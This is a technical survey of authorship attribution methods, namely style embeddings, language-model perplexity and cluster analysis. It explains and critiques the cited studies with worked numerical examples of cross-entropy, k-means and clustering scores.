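Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho trained STAR on more varied texts and in far larger batches of 16,384 texts each (*Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer*, 2023). A larger batch contains more negatives, so more of them resemble the anchor. They split long texts into separate chunks of 512 tokens and drew chunks by the same author at random. Two chunks can therefore come from the same novel, in which case the characters' names are enough to match them.

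**CISR.** Wegmann and colleagues tested how much the choice of negatives matters. Each of their triplets contained an anchor post, another post by the same person (the positive) and a post by someone else (the negative). They trained three networks with the same anchors and positives, taking the negatives from the anchor's own conversation for the first, from the same forum for the second and at random for the third.

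The network trained on random negatives reached an AUROC of 0.77 on random pairs but only 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from the same conversation. The network trained on same-conversation negatives, which became CISR, scored 0.71 and 0.69 on the same two tests. It did worse on random pairs, where topic helps distinguish authors, but its performance depended much less on topic. This is strong evidence that the training pairs matter, because only the negatives differed between the two networks.

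Wegmann and colleagues chose CISR's positives at random from the same author's posts, and 27% came from the same conversation as the anchor. Later papers, including *STEB*, incorrectly describe these positives as texts by the same author on different topics. The negatives control for topic, because the word "trout" can't distinguish two people who are both discussing trout.

Even so, a network can learn to tell authors apart by some differences in content instead of style. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of two posts in one conversation, one mentioning "my husband" and the other "my wife", which probably have different authors. When the researchers grouped posts by their CISR embeddings, the clearest patterns were in punctuation, capital letters and line breaks. In one group, 90% of the posts used a form of apostrophe that hardly appeared in the others. Whether an apostrophe is curly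 or straight often depends on the writer's phone or software, so this feature may identify a device as much as a person.

Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *StyleDistance* that forum data can control for topic only roughly, because people in the same conversation still say different things. They had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features, including contractions, long words, emojis and a formal tone. The sentences in each pair have nearly the same meaning, but one shows the feature and the other shows it less or not at all.

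In one training triplet, the anchor is a sentence in the active voice about adoring a designer's leather creation. The positive is also active but concerns rising temperatures and tropical diseases. The negative is the anchor rewritten in the passive. A network that relies on content will place the anchor closer to the negative than to the positive and get a high loss. In half of the triplets, the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor, as in this example. In the other half, its content differs from the anchor's, so that the network also learns to compare styles across unrelated texts.

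Student annotators judged the labels on the synthetic training sentences correct 92% of the time. But the labels cover only 40 chosen features, and a few of these, such as positive sentiment and humour, are arguably matters of content. The synthetic triplets don't directly train the network to recognise habits outside that list, so Patel, Zhu and colleagues mixed in CISR's real posts to capture less common features. The synthetic half also has no authors, so it teaches the network to recognise contractions whether or not they help to distinguish one person from another.

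*Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs* (Patel, Rao and colleagues, 2023) introduces LISA, a style embedding whose dimensions are designed to be readable by people. GPT-3 described the style of 10,000 Reddit posts in response to 93 prompts, then turned the descriptions into short statements that begin "The author". The researchers selected 768 of the almost 1.3 million statements and trained a smaller network to estimate, from 0 to 1, how well each one fits a text. For the post "Lol right on", the statement that the author is laughing scores 1.00.

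LISA's labels are sometimes inaccurate. When the researchers checked 2,000 high-scoring statements by hand, they classed 10% as fundamental errors, in which the text lacked the attribute or even showed its opposite. Another 6% reflected accidental associations. For example, the statement about using two exclamation marks often scores high for excited texts, even those without exclamation marks. An expert who used LISA's labels to explain an attribution could therefore give a clear but wrong explanation.

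**MSR.** To suppress topic without tools that exist only for major languages, Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, treated the most frequent tokens in the training texts as function words and randomly hid 20% of the others. They also filled each batch with texts in a single language, because a Greek text is so easy to distinguish from a Dutch one that the network learns almost nothing from comparing them.

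Masking words at random worked better than hiding everything except a fixed list of function words. Kim and colleagues tested both methods on English text of the kinds used in training, measuring how often the right author appeared among the top eight search results. Random masking raised this rate modestly, from 22.6% to 24.7%, while the fixed list cut it to 10.3%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the fixed list did badly because the network trained on heavily masked texts and then had to process complete ones. Random masking also leaves some content words visible, so the network can still learn that one writer prefers "purchase" to "buy". MSR relies less on topic but can still use it, because nothing hides the content words when someone uses the finished model.

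### What other networks learn

Most embedding models are semantic, meaning they are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The training pairs are often two sentences that mean the same thing, or a question and a passage that answers it. In semantic training, the active and passive sentences about the leather creation would be an anchor and its positive. The network would lower its loss by giving them the same vector, which discards the difference in style. StyleDistance instead treats these two sentences as an anchor and its negative.

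A model trained to represent meaning can still learn style later. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues built LUAR by taking SBERT, a semantic model, and updating all of its weights as they trained it to distinguish authors. Even without further training, a semantic embedding can be enough to identify some authors if they keep writing about the same subjects.

Masked language models such as RoBERTa learn mainly by recovering hidden words. To fill the gap in "She read ___ he cooked", the network has to choose between "while" and "whilst". Meaning doesn't help with that choice, but formality or British spelling elsewhere in the text might. The training objective therefore rewards attention to style as well as meaning. But it doesn't reward giving texts by the same author similar vectors, so the average of the token vectors mixes style with everything else that helps to predict words.

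In *STEB*, these models did better overall than every semantic embedding, but RoBERTa retained more information about linguistic features than the style embeddings. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that training for style can make a network less sensitive to such features. That would make sense for models trained to tell authors apart, since contrastive training does not reward keeping a feature that varies as much within one person's posts as between people.

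DeBERTa-v3 is trained to spot words that a second network has replaced with plausible alternatives. This task rewards sensitivity to slightly odd word choices, and Rivera Soto and colleagues note that it resembles detecting machine-written text.

Next-word models, such as those in the GPT series, also have to predict whether a writer will use "while" or "whilst", so information about style helps them too. Each token's vector contains information only from that token and the text before it. *STEB* uses the last token's vector, the only one that draws on the whole text. But that vector serves to predict what comes next and needn't summarise the writer's habits, so it may be a poor place to look for style. The low scores of next-word models on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence that they encode little information about style.

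### The costs of learned embeddings

Unlike the word frequencies in a Delta comparison, LUAR's 512 numbers don't correspond to features an investigator can identify. An investigator who gets a high similarity can't tell from the numbers whether it comes from punctuation, such as an apostrophe, or from a topic word, such as "trout". Patel, Rao and colleagues consider this a barrier to using such models in real cases, because courts need methods that people can examine and verify.

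Learned embeddings also depend on the kind of text in their training data, which is mostly social media. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues trained separate versions of LUAR on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and tested each on all three. The Reddit version put the right Amazon reviewer among its top eight results in 69% of searches, compared with 83% for the version trained on Amazon. The gap was much larger on Reddit, where the Amazon version succeeded in 24% of searches and the Reddit version in 66%. The researchers concluded that neural authorship models are not, in general, universal.

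They attribute the difference partly to the number of Reddit users and partly to the wider range of subjects that each user writes about. If the same person posts about fishing, tax and football, a word like "trout" is less reliable for matching their texts, and the network has to learn features that stay the same across subjects. Variety within each author's texts may therefore matter as much as the number of authors. MSR's training data has little variety outside English, because all of its texts in other languages come from Wikipedia articles and editors' pages.

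A final problem is overlap between training and test data. *STEB* uses eleven datasets to test whether a model can ignore content, and StyleDistance's training data included two of them. StyleDistance leads CISR by about 12 percentage points across all eleven, but Rivera Soto and colleagues found that the lead shrinks to about 2 points without those two, so most of it came from data StyleDistance had been trained on.

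Overlap with the training data could also undermine the study of a real disputed text. Some of STAR's training books come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library that includes *Frankenstein*. Before using STAR to test who wrote the novel, a researcher would have to check whether it was in the training data under Mary Shelley's name. If it was, training would have moved its embedding closer to those of her other novels because of the label, and a close match would be no evidence that she wrote it.

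## Using a language model's own predictions to identify an author

An investigator can also compare candidates by training a language model on each one's writing, without turning texts into vectors. Each model should predict its candidate's other texts better than it predicts other people's, so the candidate whose model best predicts a disputed text is its most likely author.

### Cross-entropy

The usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text is cross-entropy:

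cross-entropy = average of −log p(next word | words so far)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Less likely words add more, and a word with probability 1 adds nothing. In practice, the average is over tokens.

In this invented example, the disputed text contains the phrase "It depends upon the weather", and each model has to predict the last three words.

| Next word | Author A's model: p | −log p | Author B's model: p | −log p |
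|---|---|---|---|---|
| "upon" | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "the" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "weather" | 0.020 | 3.91 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| Average | | 1.84 | | 2.46 |

Author A's model has the lower cross-entropy, so A is the better match. "Weather" is hard for both models to predict, but it barely affects the comparison because they give it similar probabilities. Some studies report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. Here it is 6.3 for A and 11.7 for B.

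Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.004 for A and 0.000625 for B, so the phrase favours A by 6.4 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace calculated the same kind of likelihood ratio for Hamilton and Madison, but they had to treat words as independent, whereas a language model's probabilities depend on the preceding words. So "upon" can be good evidence of authorship after "depends" but almost none after "once" at the start of a fairy tale.

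The idea is older than large language models. *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) uses a small network for each candidate in a 16-way test on text from courses. Two of the courses had the same instructor, and the networks confused these two more often than simpler models based on word sequences did. This suggests that the networks relied more on the instructor's style and less on the subject.

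### One model per author

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tested the approach on Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each author, they held back one book and trained a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on about 643,000 tokens from that author's other books. They trained every model until its cross-entropy on the training text fell to 3.0, to make the models comparable. They repeated the procedure nine more times with new random choices of books and excerpts.

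In every run, the model trained on its author's writing predicted each held-back book best. Guessing would identify the right author one time in eight.

They also applied the method to the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published as Baum's but is now generally credited to Thompson by scholars. Models trained on Thompson's *Oz* books predicted it better than those trained on Baum's. This comparison is harder than Austen against Wells because both candidates wrote about the same imaginary country. The method also attributed one non-Oz book by each of them to the correct author.

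To find out what the models had learned, Stropkay and colleagues trained new ones on three altered versions of the texts. The first kept the content words and replaced every function word with the same marker. The second kept the function words and replaced every content word with the same marker. The third replaced each word with its part of speech. The researchers then tested whether each author's model predicted that author's held-out books clearly better than other authors' books. This was true for six of the eight authors with only content words, five with only function words and three with only parts of speech. With only function words, the Austen model predicted Austen's books no better than the other authors' books.

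Stropkay and colleagues conclude that vocabulary and function words both reflect an author's style, and that grammatical structure alone differs less between authors. The conclusion about grammar is shaky. Guessing evenly among 40 parts of speech gives a cross-entropy of about 3.7, so a model could reach 3.0 after learning little more than how common each part of speech is. If training stopped at 3.0, the models had little chance to learn any author's grammar. The test also compares one model's results on different books, so an author whose prose is hard for any model to predict can look less distinctive than they are.

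A test on eight authors is enough to show that the method works, but not that it works better than older ones. The study does not compare the method with Delta, which did nearly as well in Suddaby and Ross's check on nine authors. The test texts are whole books, the easiest length for any method, and most of the authors differ in period or subject as well as style. The 80 correct answers come from a limited set of books, many of which must have appeared in several runs. The results may not carry over to criminal cases, because few suspects have left half a million words of known writing.

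### Fine-tuning and the value of content words

A model that has already learned English needs less text from each candidate. In *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) a separate copy of the pretrained model GPT-2 on each candidate's writing. They compared the results with published scores for other methods, including a classifier based on n-grams.

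| Texts | Authors | Average tokens per text | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | N-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 50 | 122 | 83.6% | 72.3% |
| Film reviews | 62 | 349 | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| News articles (CCAT50) | 50 | 506 | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| *Guardian* articles | 13 | 1,052 | 94.5% | 100% |

The fine-tuned models average 88.1% across the four collections, close to the 87.0% average for n-grams. Their large gain is on the shortest texts, which have too few words for reliable counts. The blog collection also has about 1,300 posts per author to train on.

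An investigator can see how much each word contributed to the result by subtracting the average −log p of the other candidates' models from that of the chosen author's model. In one blog post about a new fast-food restaurant, the word "towns" was the strongest evidence of who wrote it. The writer used it to compare local people with people elsewhere, and Huang, Murakami and Grieve suggest that this usage identified the writer.

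They then calculated perplexity from one class of word at a time and found nouns more useful than any class of function word. They present this as a challenge to the view, held since Mosteller and Wallace, that function words are better evidence. Writers usually have many more nouns than prepositions to choose from, so it makes sense that a single noun can be more revealing.

Their evidence is inconclusive, though. The most accurate word classes were also the most common, with a correlation above 0.95 in every collection. Huang, Murakami and Grieve reply that they averaged over the number of words, but an average over 100 nouns is still more reliable than an average over ten conjunctions. They also divided each author's texts at random into training and test sets. Although some obvious markers of topic are hidden in the collections, a blogger who often writes about the same town will do so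 in both sets, and the nouns will reflect this.

### One model for all candidates

Training a model for every candidate is slow, and there often isn't enough text to do it. Hu, Zheng and Huang avoided training altogether in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution* (2024). They gave a general model one known text by a candidate, followed by the words "Here is the text from the same author:", and measured the probability it assigned to the disputed text. They repeated this for each candidate and applied Bayes' theorem, treating all candidates as equally likely beforehand.

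With ten candidates and one known text from each, Meta's Llama-3-70B identified the right author in 85 of 100 tests on film reviews and 82 of 100 on blogs. With 50 candidates, accuracy on the reviews was 76%. The method is much more accurate than asking a model to name the author. When Hu and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama-3-70B on the reviews, accuracy was 79% using its probabilities and 31% using its direct answers.

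However, the probabilities give unreliable odds. In the paper's worked example, the log-probability of a review is −958.41 after a text by one candidate and −964.51 after a text by another. Taken literally, the difference of 6.1 means odds of about 450 to 1, which is hard to believe from one short review. The calculation assumes that the known texts identify each author's style without ambiguity, but one review isn't enough to do that.

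This method also doesn't separate style from topic, because a known text about trout will help the model predict any other text about trout, whoever wrote it.

### The one-shot method

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, tackled the topic problem by telling the model in advance what the disputed text is about. The method has four steps:

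1. A language model paraphrases both the known and the disputed text in the driest, simplest style it can.
2. A second model receives the known text's paraphrase and then the known text itself, as an example of how to turn one into the other.
3. It then receives the disputed text's paraphrase.
4. The score is the log-probability it gives to the disputed text in its original wording.

The paraphrase supplies most of the content, so the example helps mainly by showing how its author would phrase it. To attribute a text, the researchers average the scores over each candidate's known texts and choose the candidate with the highest average.

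The tests used corporate emails, fiction and fan fiction from the PAN competitions, mostly in texts of no more than 384 tokens, and compared the method with style embeddings, including LUAR, STAR, CISR and StyleDistance. On English fan fiction from 2019, with nine candidates, the method was right 89% of the time using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, against 76% for STAR, the best of the embeddings. With a one-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell to 72%. The method's lead was much larger in Spanish, at 74% against 35%, even though two of the embeddings were multilingual. No method did well on the emails, where the Llama model scored 21% and the best embedding 20%.

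Verification is harder because some texts are easier to predict than others, no matter who wrote the example. The researchers therefore compared each score with the scores the same text received when the model was shown examples from ten other texts. They tested this version on fan fiction, Stack Exchange posts and Reddit posts, using a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

The 2023 Reddit tests vary in how much topic helps identify the author. On the easiest version, STAR had an F1 score of 0.79 and the one-shot method 0.78. On the hardest, where topic helps least, STAR fell to 0.60 and the one-shot method to 0.68. CISR was the best embedding on the hardest version, at 0.64, which is consistent with its training on people in the same conversation.

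Much of that lead depends on the ten extra texts, which came from the same collection as the test. An investigator may not have such suitable texts. When the researchers instead compared each score with the score for no example, the method reached about 0.65, roughly level with CISR.

The paraphrase seems to reduce the influence of topic. When Miralles-González and colleagues left it out and had the model continue from one text to the other, results dropped sharply on tests where topic doesn't reveal the author, but hardly changed and sometimes improved on tests where it does. This is also a reason for caution about the 2024 blog results, which came from a method without a paraphrase. The paraphrase controls for topic only partially, because it loses some details and an example on the same subject can help the model fill them in.

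Removing topic before training is a way to control for it with less computation. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) introduces LambdaG, a verification method in which small models learn which words tend to follow each other in the known author's writing and in other people's. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) describes the steps, starting with replacing content words with their parts of speech. The score measures how much better the known author's model predicts the disputed text than the other models do. Researchers then use cases with known answers to convert the scores into likelihood ratios, which corrects inflated odds like the 450 to 1 above.

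### Identifying an author from one sentence

In Eder's tests, Delta usually needed samples of several thousand words. *Looking for the inner music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) used single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 authors. It used prediction differently from the studies above, by fine-tuning language models to continue each sentence with its author's name.

The best model, Llama-3 with eight billion parameters, identified the right author for about 61% of the test sentences, compared with less than 4% for guessing. Many of these sentences came from novels that also supplied training sentences. On novels left out of training, the two best models were still about 6.5 times as accurate as guessing. Two older methods, an SVM and Cosine Delta, also beat guessing on these single sentences, but by a smaller margin.

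Word order mattered a great deal. When Hicke and Mimno shuffled the words in each sentence, Flan-T5 XL, a Google model that had been among the best, did worse than the SVM, which ignores word order. Hiding function words also hurt performance, but hiding the same number of random words hurt it slightly more. This supports the view that content words carry information about authorship, and is better evidence than the noun test because the same number of words were hidden in both cases.

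### Memorised books

A model may recognise a famous novel because the novel was in its training data. The name "Mrs. Sowerberry" is enough to identify *Oliver Twist* without any knowledge of Dickens's style. Leaving a novel out of fine-tuning doesn't solve this, since the novel and its author's name may have been in the original training data.

Hicke and Mimno tested whether the models could already recognize authors by asking them to name the author of each sentence before any fine-tuning. Llama-3 was right for 33% of all sentences and 88% of those by Dickens. It did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on Dickens fell to 44%, and of the 134 Dickens sentences it then got right, it had also gotten 133 right before fine-tuning. For Marie Corelli, a much less famous novelist, accuracy rose from 1.3% to 62%, so the model must have learned to recognize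 her almost entirely from the fine-tuning.

Flan-T5 XL identified the right author for only one of more than 8,000 sentences before fine-tuning, but did almost as well as Llama-3 afterwards. This is the study's best evidence that a model can identify authors from single sentences without having memorised the books, though it isn't conclusive, because a model can retain information that a particular question doesn't elicit.

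*Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using new texts. It collected 1,406 poems in classical Chinese forms by 30 living writers and tested whether models could pick a poem's author from four candidates. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 96% of the time on a famous anthology of Tang dynasty poems. On the new poems, it was right 37% of the time when given three examples from each candidate, compared with 25% for guessing. Human experts scored 65% on the new poems, so the poems did contain stylistic clues to their authors.

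Memory of the poems probably explains much of this gap, but perhaps not all of it. A model has also seen far more of a Tang poet's work than three examples, and knowing an author's work well is a legitimate way to recognise their style. The test asked models for an answer, which Hu and colleagues found to be a poor way to use what models have learned.

The studies based on probabilities deal with memorisation in different ways. Stropkay and colleagues rule it out by training their models from scratch without the held-back books. Huang, Murakami and Grieve argue that GPT-2's original training data contained little or none of their test material, and that any memorisation would make no difference because every candidate's model is fine-tuned from the same one. The second argument is mostly right, but fine-tuning on some of Dickens's novels, or putting one in the prompt, could make it easier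 for a model to recall another. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Miralles-González and colleagues tested whether their models had already been trained on the texts.

An unpublished anonymous letter is unlikely to be in a model's training data, but *Federalist* No. 55 probably appears there many times, along with two centuries of argument about who wrote it. The model's attribution of that essay would therefore be worth little as independent evidence.

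## Cluster analysis and how to read its scores

The methods described so far compare a disputed text with samples of each candidate's writing. In cluster analysis, a program instead sorts texts into groups by similarity, without using the candidates' names. The researcher then checks whether the groups match the authors, the topics or something else.

Clustering is a useful test of a representation, such as a list of word frequencies or an embedding. An SVM trained on labelled texts can rely on one word among thousands that distinguishes the authors. Clustering uses no labels, so its groups reflect whatever most affects the distances between texts. If posts about trout group together regardless of author, topic dominates the representation, though the representation may still contain plenty of information about authors.

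### How k-means works

The best-known method, k-means, divides texts into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. The program takes four steps:

1. Pick k texts as the starting centres.
2. Assign every text to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the texts assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no text changes group.

Each round reduces the total squared distance between the texts and their centres, or leaves it unchanged.

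In this invented example, authors A and B have each written two texts about fishing and two about tax. The numbers are rates per thousand words.

| | "upon" (first text, second text) | Fishing words (first text, second text) |
|---|---|---|
| A on fishing | 3, 5 | 9, 11 |
| A on tax | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |
| B on fishing | 0, 2 | 9, 11 |
| B on tax | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

"Upon" separates the authors perfectly. Suppose k is 2 and the program uses each author's first fishing text, (3, 9) and (0, 9), as the starting centres. The first grouping partly follows "upon". One group contains all of A's texts and two of B's, and the other contains B's other two. The centres then move to about (3.3, 5.7) and (0, 5), and one of B's tax texts changes group. By the third round, one group contains the fishing texts and the other contains the tax texts, and the fourth round changes nothing.

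The total squared distance is 30 for groups by topic and 174 for groups by author, because the rate of fishing words varies much more than the rate of "upon". Converting the rates to z-scores, as Delta does, narrows the gap to 8.2 against 10.5, but grouping by topic still gives the lower total.

If the researcher leaves out the fishing words, the best two groups match the two authors. Even then, k-means can miss this grouping. If it starts from a text with no "upon" and one with a rate of three, it stops with two of B's texts in one group and the remaining six texts in the other. Researchers therefore usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the grouping with the smallest total.

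### Medoids and trees

Partitioning around medoids is similar, but the centre of each group, the medoid, is always one of the texts. The program swaps medoids for other texts as long as each swap reduces the total distance between the texts and their nearest medoid. The method needs only a table of distances, so it can use Burrows's Delta directly. Extreme texts also affect a medoid less than they affect an average.

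Hierarchical clustering starts with every text in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. These merges form a tree. The researcher doesn't have to choose k beforehand but does have to decide where to cut the tree. The same texts can also produce different trees depending on how "closest" is defined. One common rule uses the average distance between the members of two groups, while Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance.

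### Purity, V-measure and the adjusted Rand index

Researchers score a grouping by comparing its clusters with true classes, such as authors. The simplest score is purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common class in their cluster:

purity = (1/N) × Σ (number of texts from the cluster's most common class)

Here N is the number of texts and the sum is over all clusters. When k-means groups the eight texts by topic, each cluster has four texts on one topic, so purity against topic is (4 + 4)/8 = 1. Each cluster also has two texts by each author, so purity against author is (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5.

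A purity of 0.5 is the lowest possible score here, because purity can never fall below the share of the largest class. Call the largest class L. In every cluster, the most common class has at least as many texts as L has in that cluster, so the sum of these counts over all clusters is at least the number of texts in L. Purity is that sum divided by the total number of texts, so it is at least L's share. If one author wrote 90 of 100 texts, even random clusters have a purity of at least 0.9.

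Purity is hard to interpret without the class sizes, because its minimum is the largest class's share of the texts. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) applies k-means to three collections of French texts, using embeddings from thirteen models, and reports a best purity of 0.76. If the collections are equally large, the minimum is 0.33, and a score of 0.76 means the clusters match the collections fairly well. If one collection holds two thirds of the texts, the minimum is 0.67, and 0.76 is a poor score.

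Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters. It reaches 1 if every text has its own.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a text's cluster reveals about its class. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of texts in each class. A common version of NMI is:

NMI = 2 × [H(class) − H(class | cluster)] / [H(class) + H(cluster)]

H(class | cluster) is the uncertainty about a text's class that remains once we know its cluster. In the example, knowing the cluster removes all uncertainty about topic and none about author, so NMI is 1 for topic and 0 for author.

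V-measure combines two scores. Homogeneity is 1 when each cluster contains a single class, and completeness is 1 when each class stays in a single cluster:

homogeneity = 1 − H(class | cluster) / H(class)

completeness = 1 − H(cluster | class) / H(cluster)

V-measure = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

The result always equals the version of NMI above. Its two components are still useful because they distinguish clusters that mix authors from clusters that split one author's work.

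The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of texts and corrects for chance:

adjusted Rand index = (matching pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

A matching pair shares both a cluster and a class. Eight texts form 28 pairs. When the clusters follow topic, 12 pairs share a cluster, 12 share an author and 4 share both. Random clusters of the same sizes would give 12 × 12 / 28 = 5.14 matching pairs on average. The maximum is the average of the cluster and author pair counts, which is 12 because both are 12. The index against author is therefore (4 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14) = −0.17. It is negative because topic clusters split each author's texts evenly, so slightly fewer same-author pairs share a cluster than would be expected by chance.

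The scores can disagree sharply about the same clusters:

| Clusters | True classes | Purity | NMI and V-measure | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight texts, grouped by topic | Topics | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight texts, grouped by topic | Authors | 0.5 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Eight texts, each in its own cluster | Authors | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75 novels in 25 clusters of three, never two by the same author | Authors (25, with three novels each) | 0.33 | 0.66 | −0.03 |

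The clusters in the last row are the worst possible, since no cluster contains two novels by the same author. Only the adjusted Rand index makes this failure obvious. V-measure is still 0.66, because knowing a novel's cluster narrows its possible authors from 25 to three.

### The number of clusters

K-means always returns k groups, even if the texts form no natural groups. In tests, researchers often set k to the true number of classes, which someone with a pile of anonymous letters wouldn't know. Even with the right k, the groups may not match the authors. If one of three authors wrote both novels and letters, k-means may split that author's work by genre and merge the other two authors.

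For *STEB*, Rivera Soto and colleagues set k to the true number of clusters and calculated V-measure on 53 datasets, whose labels include authors, levels of formality and the language models that generated the texts. The average scores were low, with STAR highest at 0.26 and function-word counts at 0.07. V-measure doesn't correct for chance, so even these scores may be partly due to chance.

LUAR-CRUD averaged 0.20 on clustering, although its mean reciprocal rank on authorship retrieval was 0.78, the best of the 40 representations. The two scales aren't comparable, but clustering is also the stricter test. Retrieval succeeds if one text by the right author is close to the query, while clustering requires all of an author's texts to be close together and far from everyone else's. A low clustering score is therefore weak evidence that an embedding can't help identify authors.

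Some methods don't need k. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) uses HDBSCAN, which groups densely packed texts and can leave stray texts without a group. But the researcher still has to make choices that affect the clusters. The study tried minimum cluster sizes of 100, 150 and 200 posts, so a distinctive style that appeared in only 50 posts could not have formed a cluster of its own.

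### Novels by 25 authors

In *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) clustered separate collections of English, French and German novels, each with three novels by each of 25 authors. They divided each collection of 75 novels into 25 clusters by partitioning around medoids, and scored the results with the adjusted Rand index. Jannidis and colleagues had used purity for the same novels.

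With Cosine Delta, the index stayed above 0.9 for a wide range of word lists, so most novels were grouped by author. Burrows's Delta did less well, especially with lists of more than 5,000 words. Z-scores were essential, since raw frequencies gave poor clusters on the German novels however long the list was. Without z-scores, words outside the top 100 were too rare to affect the distances.

Pronin and Kazartsev repeated the experiment in 2026 with a new measure, Rank-Turbulence Delta, which compares the words' ranks instead of their rates. Like Cosine Delta, it performed consistently well across the three languages, and on average it worked best with 500 to 2,000 words. Clustering got worse when they gave more weight to the highest-ranked words. They conclude that words of medium frequency carry much of the information about an author's style.

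That conclusion needs some caution, because word lists this long include many words that reflect a novel's content. In the English novels, the words ranked 901 to 905 are "gold", "Robert", "sky", "couldn" (from "couldn't") and "honest". An author who reuses a character or setting will repeat the same names and nouns, which could put those novels in the same cluster. The high scores are strong evidence that word frequencies can identify novelists, but weaker evidence that they do so through style alone.

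The words that distinguish two authors also depend on which of their works are in the collection. Pronin and Kazartsev repeatedly drew new samples from 31 works by Tolstoy and Dostoevsky, with some works appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all. On average, only about 16 to 20 of the 30 most influential words stayed the same, depending on the measure. Changing the length of the word list made much less difference.

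### Translators, periods and maps

A strong factor can hide a weaker one. *Clustering by compression* measures how similar two texts are by how much a file-compression program can shorten them. Works by Gogol, Dostoevsky, Tolstoy, Chekhov and Bulgakov grouped perfectly by author in Russian. In English translation, the grouping had errors and partly followed the translators. The translations may well have kept some of the authors' habits, but the translators' habits were strong enough to disrupt the groups.

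The date of a text can also dominate the grouping, as it did on Pronin and Kazartsev's maps of 639 Russian works by 89 authors. They judged the groups by eye. They had reduced every word to its dictionary form, so the grouping by period can't come from changes in word endings, though it can come from changes in vocabulary. Some of it may also come from authorship, because most writers belong to one period. Still, if an anonymous story from the 1850s is compared with candidates from different centuries, the closest match could easily be the wrong author from the right period.

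Their maps come from UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbours, then arranges all the texts on a flat map so that linked texts are close together and others are further apart.

A flat map can't preserve all the distances. In three dimensions, four texts can all be equally far from one another, like the corners of a triangular pyramid, but on a flat map only three can. Much more is lost when each text is represented by hundreds of numbers. UMAP prioritises keeping neighbours together, so the size of a group on the map and the width of the gap beside it are unreliable. The picture also depends on how many neighbours the researcher sets UMAP to consider, since a small number tends to produce many small clumps and a large number brings out broader groups.

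### Who writes political texts

Politicians often sign texts that their staff wrote. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (Iakovlev and Littvay, 2026) tests whether clusters can reveal who wrote them. It uses UMAP to map six collections of texts by their character trigrams, then colours the maps by author or another known label.

They scored most of the maps by silhouette, which measures how well each text fits its labelled group:

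silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the text's average distance to the other texts in its own group, and b is its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and negative when texts are closer to another group than to their own. Iakovlev and Littvay calculated it from positions on the map, so the map's distortions also affect the score.

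One collection contained 4,000 tweets from Donald Trump's account during the 2016 campaign, when Trump usually used an Android phone and his staff used an iPhone. The average silhouette for the two devices was 0.21, but it fell to 0.09 when the characters from web links were removed and to 0.08 when those from hashtags were removed too. Most of the apparent difference between authors was therefore in formatting. Burrows's Delta separated the devices almost perfectly in blocks of 50 tweets, but this isn't clean evidence of authorship either. The iPhone's share of tweets rose from 2% to more than 70% during the campaign, so the devices also differ in date and in the kind of post.

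UMAP completely separated 14 Trump speeches given with a teleprompter from nine improvised ones, but the groups overlapped in maps made with two other methods. Videos showed that Trump had often departed from the script in the teleprompter speeches that lay closer to the improvised group. Several people wrote for the campaign, but the scripted speeches formed no clusters that could correspond to individual writers. A set of 466 speeches by Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, also formed no stable clusters. Editing and delivery may have smoothed out the writers' differences, so a lack of clusters doesn't mean there was only one writer.

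The method worked best on reports by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress and often names its analysts. The largest test used 1,109 reports on American law by 282 analysts. The eight most prolific analysts had an average silhouette of 0.41. Several of them had reports in more than one separate group on the map, probably because they wrote in different report formats, so someone without the names could have mistaken one analyst for two.

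In a smaller set of 167 short reports, which kept the format constant, the silhouette score for the seven most prolific analysts was 0.47. But 27 of Keith Bea's 29 reports were about emergencies and disasters, and 16 of Robert Keith's 17 were about the congressional budget process, so topic leakage alone could separate these two analysts. Good clusters by author can't prove that a representation captures style when each author has one topic.

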